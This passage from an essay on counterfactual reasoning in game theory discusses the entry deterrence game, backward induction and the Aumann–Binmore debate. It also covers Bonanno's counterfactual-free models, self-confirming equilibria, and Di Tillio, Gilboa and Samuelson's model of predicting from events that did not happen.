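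shminux replied that listing worlds only describes them and doesn't require simulating anyone. There are four worlds with the payoffs above, and we find their probabilities by learning more about the players. This avoids the loop, but Taylor noted that it works only because the four worlds leave so much out. None of them contains the other player's list of worlds. Some omission like this is unavoidable even with a single player, Taylor added, because otherwise each world on her list would have to contain a description of all the others.

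Player 1 needs to know what the list leaves out. Let *a* be the probability that player 2 chooses 1 if player 1 does, and *b* the probability that he chooses 1 if she chooses 0. She averages 9*a* − 1 by choosing 1 and 9*b* by choosing 0, so under EDT she should choose 1 if *a* − *b* is above 1/9. For player 2, the threshold is 1/10. Someone with a record of many such pairs could estimate these probabilities. Players without a record have to think about each other, and may then run into Taylor's loop again.

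shminux also said that if the players randomise, one of the possible worlds will contain a Nash equilibrium in which each is indifferent to the other's decision. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only her own. This game has no equilibrium of the kind he describes. Each player gets 1 more by choosing 0, whatever the other does, so neither has any reason to randomise. Neither is indifferent to the other's decision, which is worth 9 to player 1 and 10 to player 2. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and receive nothing, although both would prefer the world where they choose 1. And to find an equilibrium, we change one player's choice while holding the other's fixed, which shminux had refused to do with the twins.

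### A fight that never happens

When players take turns, a move that nobody makes can explain why a player chose as they did. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If it enters, the incumbent can start a price war or share the market. The table gives two versions of the game, which differ only in how much a price war costs the incumbent.

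| | Entrant receives | Incumbent receives if fighting is cheap | Incumbent receives if fighting is costly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent shares | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Game theorists usually solve such games by backward induction, starting with the last move and working back. If fighting is cheap, the incumbent would fight an entrant, since fighting earns it 4 rather than 3. The entrant would then lose 2, so it stays out. The record of what happened includes only the entrant staying out and the incumbent collecting 10. Because it contains no price war, it doesn't show why staying out was rational.

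The costly version can leave the same record. The incumbent would now do better to share, so by backward induction the entrant should enter. But if the incumbent threatens to fight and the entrant believes it, the entrant stays out and the incumbent never has to bear the cost of fighting. This is also a Nash equilibrium. Kamiński (2017), in *Backward Induction*, notes that the method proved especially useful for Thomas Schelling's distinction between credible and incredible threats. Drawing that distinction here requires knowing what the incumbent would do after an entry that never takes place. Records from other markets might help, but if such threats always work, those records contain no entries either.

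Aumann wrote in 1995 that we can't discuss rationality, or even decision making, without counterfactuals. Deciding means choosing among alternatives, so we have to consider what would happen if we did something else. In a game, this includes what other people would do. The usual notion of a strategy reflects this by specifying a response to every situation in which the player could have to move, whether or not the situation arises. Robert Stalnaker, whose theory of conditionals many game theorists use, adds that what a player believes would happen may differ from what would happen. I may believe that a vase would break if I dropped it because I think it is glass, when it is plastic and wouldn't break. Similarly, an entrant may believe a threat that the incumbent wouldn't carry out.

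Backward induction also raises a question about what players would think. Ann and Bob take turns, and either can end the game by stopping:

| | Ann receives | Bob receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 6 |

Ann would stop at move 3, because she gets 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing. Bob would therefore stop at move 2, and so Ann stops at move 1. But Bob gets to move only if Ann continues at move 1, which by this reasoning a rational player doesn't do. He might then conclude that she will continue again at move 3. If he thinks she will do so with probability *s*, continuing is worth 6*s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 + 3*s* to him, which is more than 4 if *s* is above 1/3. If he would continue, Ann should continue at move 1, because she could then stop at move 3 and get 4 instead of 2. So whether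 she is right to stop at move 1 depends on what Bob would conclude from a move she doesn't make.

Aumann argued that players will reach the backward-induction outcome if their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Binmore objected that we then need to know what players would believe if someone they took to be rational made an irrational move. Part of the disagreement is about what "rational" means. Aumann distinguished material rationality, which requires players to be rational only at moves the game reaches, from substantive rationality, which also requires that they would be rational at the other moves. Backward induction seems to need substantive rationality, because it relies on Bob being rational at a move he never gets to make. Kamiński reports that in Centipede, a game with a similar structure, experimental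 results differ dramatically from the backward-induction prediction.

### Recording only what happens

Bonanno's models characterise backward induction using only material rationality and no counterfactuals. In *A dynamic epistemic characterization of backward induction without counterfactuals*, Bonanno (2013) judges each choice by the beliefs the player has when she makes it. In the version in *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games* (Bonanno, 2018), a state of the world specifies which moves the players actually make and what each of them believes when she gets to move, but not what anyone would do at a move the game never reaches.

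Most models in game theory assume that a player already knows which act she is taking, so to compare it with an alternative, she has to imagine a world she knows isn't hers. Bonanno instead models her beliefs before she chooses, and requires that for each available act, she considers possible at least one state in which she takes it. This follows Levi and Spohn, who argued that a deliberating agent should not predict her own choice.

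Suppose the entrant in fact stays out. Before choosing, it considers two states possible, one in which it stays out and one in which it enters and the incumbent fights. It therefore believes "if I enter, the incumbent will fight". This is the "if" of ordinary logic, which led the program in the five-and-ten problem to take the $5. It causes no problem here because the entrant still considers entering possible, so the belief carries information about the state where it enters.

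Bonanno places three conditions on the players who actually get to move:

- Their beliefs are correct, in the sense that each of them considers the actual state possible.
- They are rational, so none of them believes that some other act would be better for her even at its worst than her actual choice would be at its best.
- They are certain what will follow each of their available acts.

In games where everyone sees all the earlier moves and nobody moves twice, these conditions produce exactly the outcomes of Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. The entrant who stays out meets the conditions in both versions of the entry game, even when the threat is a bluff.

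To get backward induction, Bonanno adds a condition on what players believe about each other. The first player must believe that, whatever she does, the next player will meet all three conditions and will believe the same about whoever moves after that, and so on to the end of the game. If the incumbent gets 4 from fighting and 3 from sharing, the entrant can still expect a fight. If the incumbent gets only 1 from fighting, the entrant must expect it to share, and so the entrant enters. With this condition, the models produce exactly the backward-induction outcomes, including in games where players move more than once. *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction* (Bonanno, 2014) extends the approach to games in which players can't see every earlier move, and drops the requirement that their beliefs be correct.

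This shows that one can characterise backward induction without describing what anyone would do at unreached moves. Leong's objection that only one of the listed worlds is actual has the same answer as in Newcomb's problem, since the entrant hasn't ruled out the others when it chooses. However, the models can't represent an agent that has already worked out what it will do, because they require every act to remain open. They also don't answer Binmore's question. Ann will stop at move 1 if she believes that Bob would still expect her to be rational if she continued, but Bonanno assumes this belief without explaining why she should have it.

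### Beliefs that nobody tests

When the entrant stays out, its belief that the incumbent would fight counts as correct in Bonanno's models, even if the incumbent was bluffing. Bonanno acknowledges that the models can't be used to determine whether a player is right about what would happen if she acted differently. In *Rational play in games*, Bonanno (2021) questions whether this limitation matters if we only want to know what rational players do.

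He discusses a game devised by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. Player 1 can stop or continue, and if she continues, player 2 can do the same. If both continue, they get 1 each. If either stops, player 3 chooses left or right without knowing which of them stopped. If player 3 chooses left, player 1 gets nothing if she was the one who stopped, but player 2 gets 3 if he was. If player 3 chooses right, these payoffs are reversed. Suppose player 1 expects left and player 2 expects right. Then both continue, and player 3 never moves. Their expectations can't both be correct, but neither player sees any evidence against their own. Fudenberg and Levine call this a self-confirming equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because whichever way player 3 would go, either player 1 or player 2 could have got 3 by stopping.

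Bonanno asks why we need to settle what player 3 would have done, since the players' choices already make sense given their beliefs. This seems right if we want to explain the choices, but someone advising player 1 would want to know, because player 1 should stop if player 3 would choose right.

Sometimes the theory itself gives more than one answer. In a game from Andrés Perea, player 1 can end the game and get 3. If she doesn't, she and player 2 choose simultaneously, with these payoffs (hers first):

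| | Player 2 plays *e* | Player 2 plays *f* | Player 2 plays *g* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 plays *c* | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays *d* | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

*g* is never player 2's best move. Once we remove it, *c* is better than *d* for player 1, so under backward induction player 2 would play *e*. But player 2 might instead reason that player 1 gave up a sure 3, which only makes sense if she hopes for the 4 that *d* could bring. He would then play *f*. This is forward induction, in which players try to interpret earlier moves as part of a rational plan. Both methods predict that player 1 will take the 3, so they differ only over a move that player 2 never makes.

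Bonanno's models leave out counterfactuals, but this doesn't settle whether to list two worlds or four in the dispute about the twins. Without a further condition, the models would let a player believe that her opponent's choice will match hers even though the opponent can't see what she does. *Rational play in games* calls such beliefs "causally flawed" and adds a condition to exclude them. The belief "if I cooperate, my twin will too, and if I defect, my twin will too" is one of these. We still have to decide which beliefs to allow, and excluding this one relies on causation.

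### Can unmade moves help with prediction?

In *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals*, Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson (2011) ask whether thinking about what didn't happen can improve predictions about what will. In their model, an agent assigns weights to hypotheses, drops those that events refute, and predicts by comparing the total weight of the remaining hypotheses that support each outcome. To answer a counterfactual question, she uses hypotheses that are consistent with what happened and also imply something about the alternative.

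If we ask what would have happened had someone put her hand in a fire, every hypothesis with any weight implies that her hand would have burned. If we ask what would have happened without gravity, we have no idea, because past events have tested none of the relevant hypotheses. The question of what would have happened if the US government had rescued the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 falls in between. Some rules that fit the actual history imply that a rescue would have prevented the crisis, and others imply that it wouldn't.

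Suppose an agent is certain of the answer to such a question and adds it to her records as though she had observed it. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that her predictions don't change. The imaginary observation could only eliminate hypotheses that disagree with it, and she already gives those no weight because she is certain of the answer.

This result supports the pure-reality view, but it assumes an agent who has thought of every hypothesis in advance and knows everything that follows from each. Real people don't meet that standard. They may notice a new regularity, or realise that they have weighted their hypotheses badly, only when they work through a case that didn't happen. People can also bring in new assumptions when they answer a counterfactual question, as statisticians do when they fill in missing data. That can improve predictions when data are scarce, though Di Tillio and colleagues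 warn that people may fill in whatever suits their political opinions. Other counterfactual beliefs may be left over from earlier decisions, when the agent had to predict the results of acts she could still choose.

The model also shows that an agent needs general rules as well as a list of complete worlds to reason about counterfactuals. Each complete world fits either the actual history or the alternative, but not both. If she gives weight only to complete worlds and crosses them out as events refute them, she will have none left that describe the Lehman rescue. With general rules, she can also revise a counterfactual belief after the event. For example, if John studied for an exam instead of going to a party and we later learn that he failed, we become more confident that he would also have failed if he had gone to the party.

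Di Tillio and colleagues suggest applying the model to backward induction. Suppose Bob's experience of other games leads him to give weight to three hypotheses: that players follow backward induction in the last move, in the last two moves, and in the last three. If Ann continues at move 1, she refutes only the hypothesis about the last three moves. Bob still expects her to stop at move 3, so he stops at move 2, and Ann was right to think that she would get 1 less by continuing. This answers Binmore's question using only what Bob has seen other players do. But the answer depends on his weights, as Di Tillio and colleagues acknowledge. If the players he has met who continued once usually continued again, he would continue too, and Ann would get 2 less by stopping at move 1 than by continuing.
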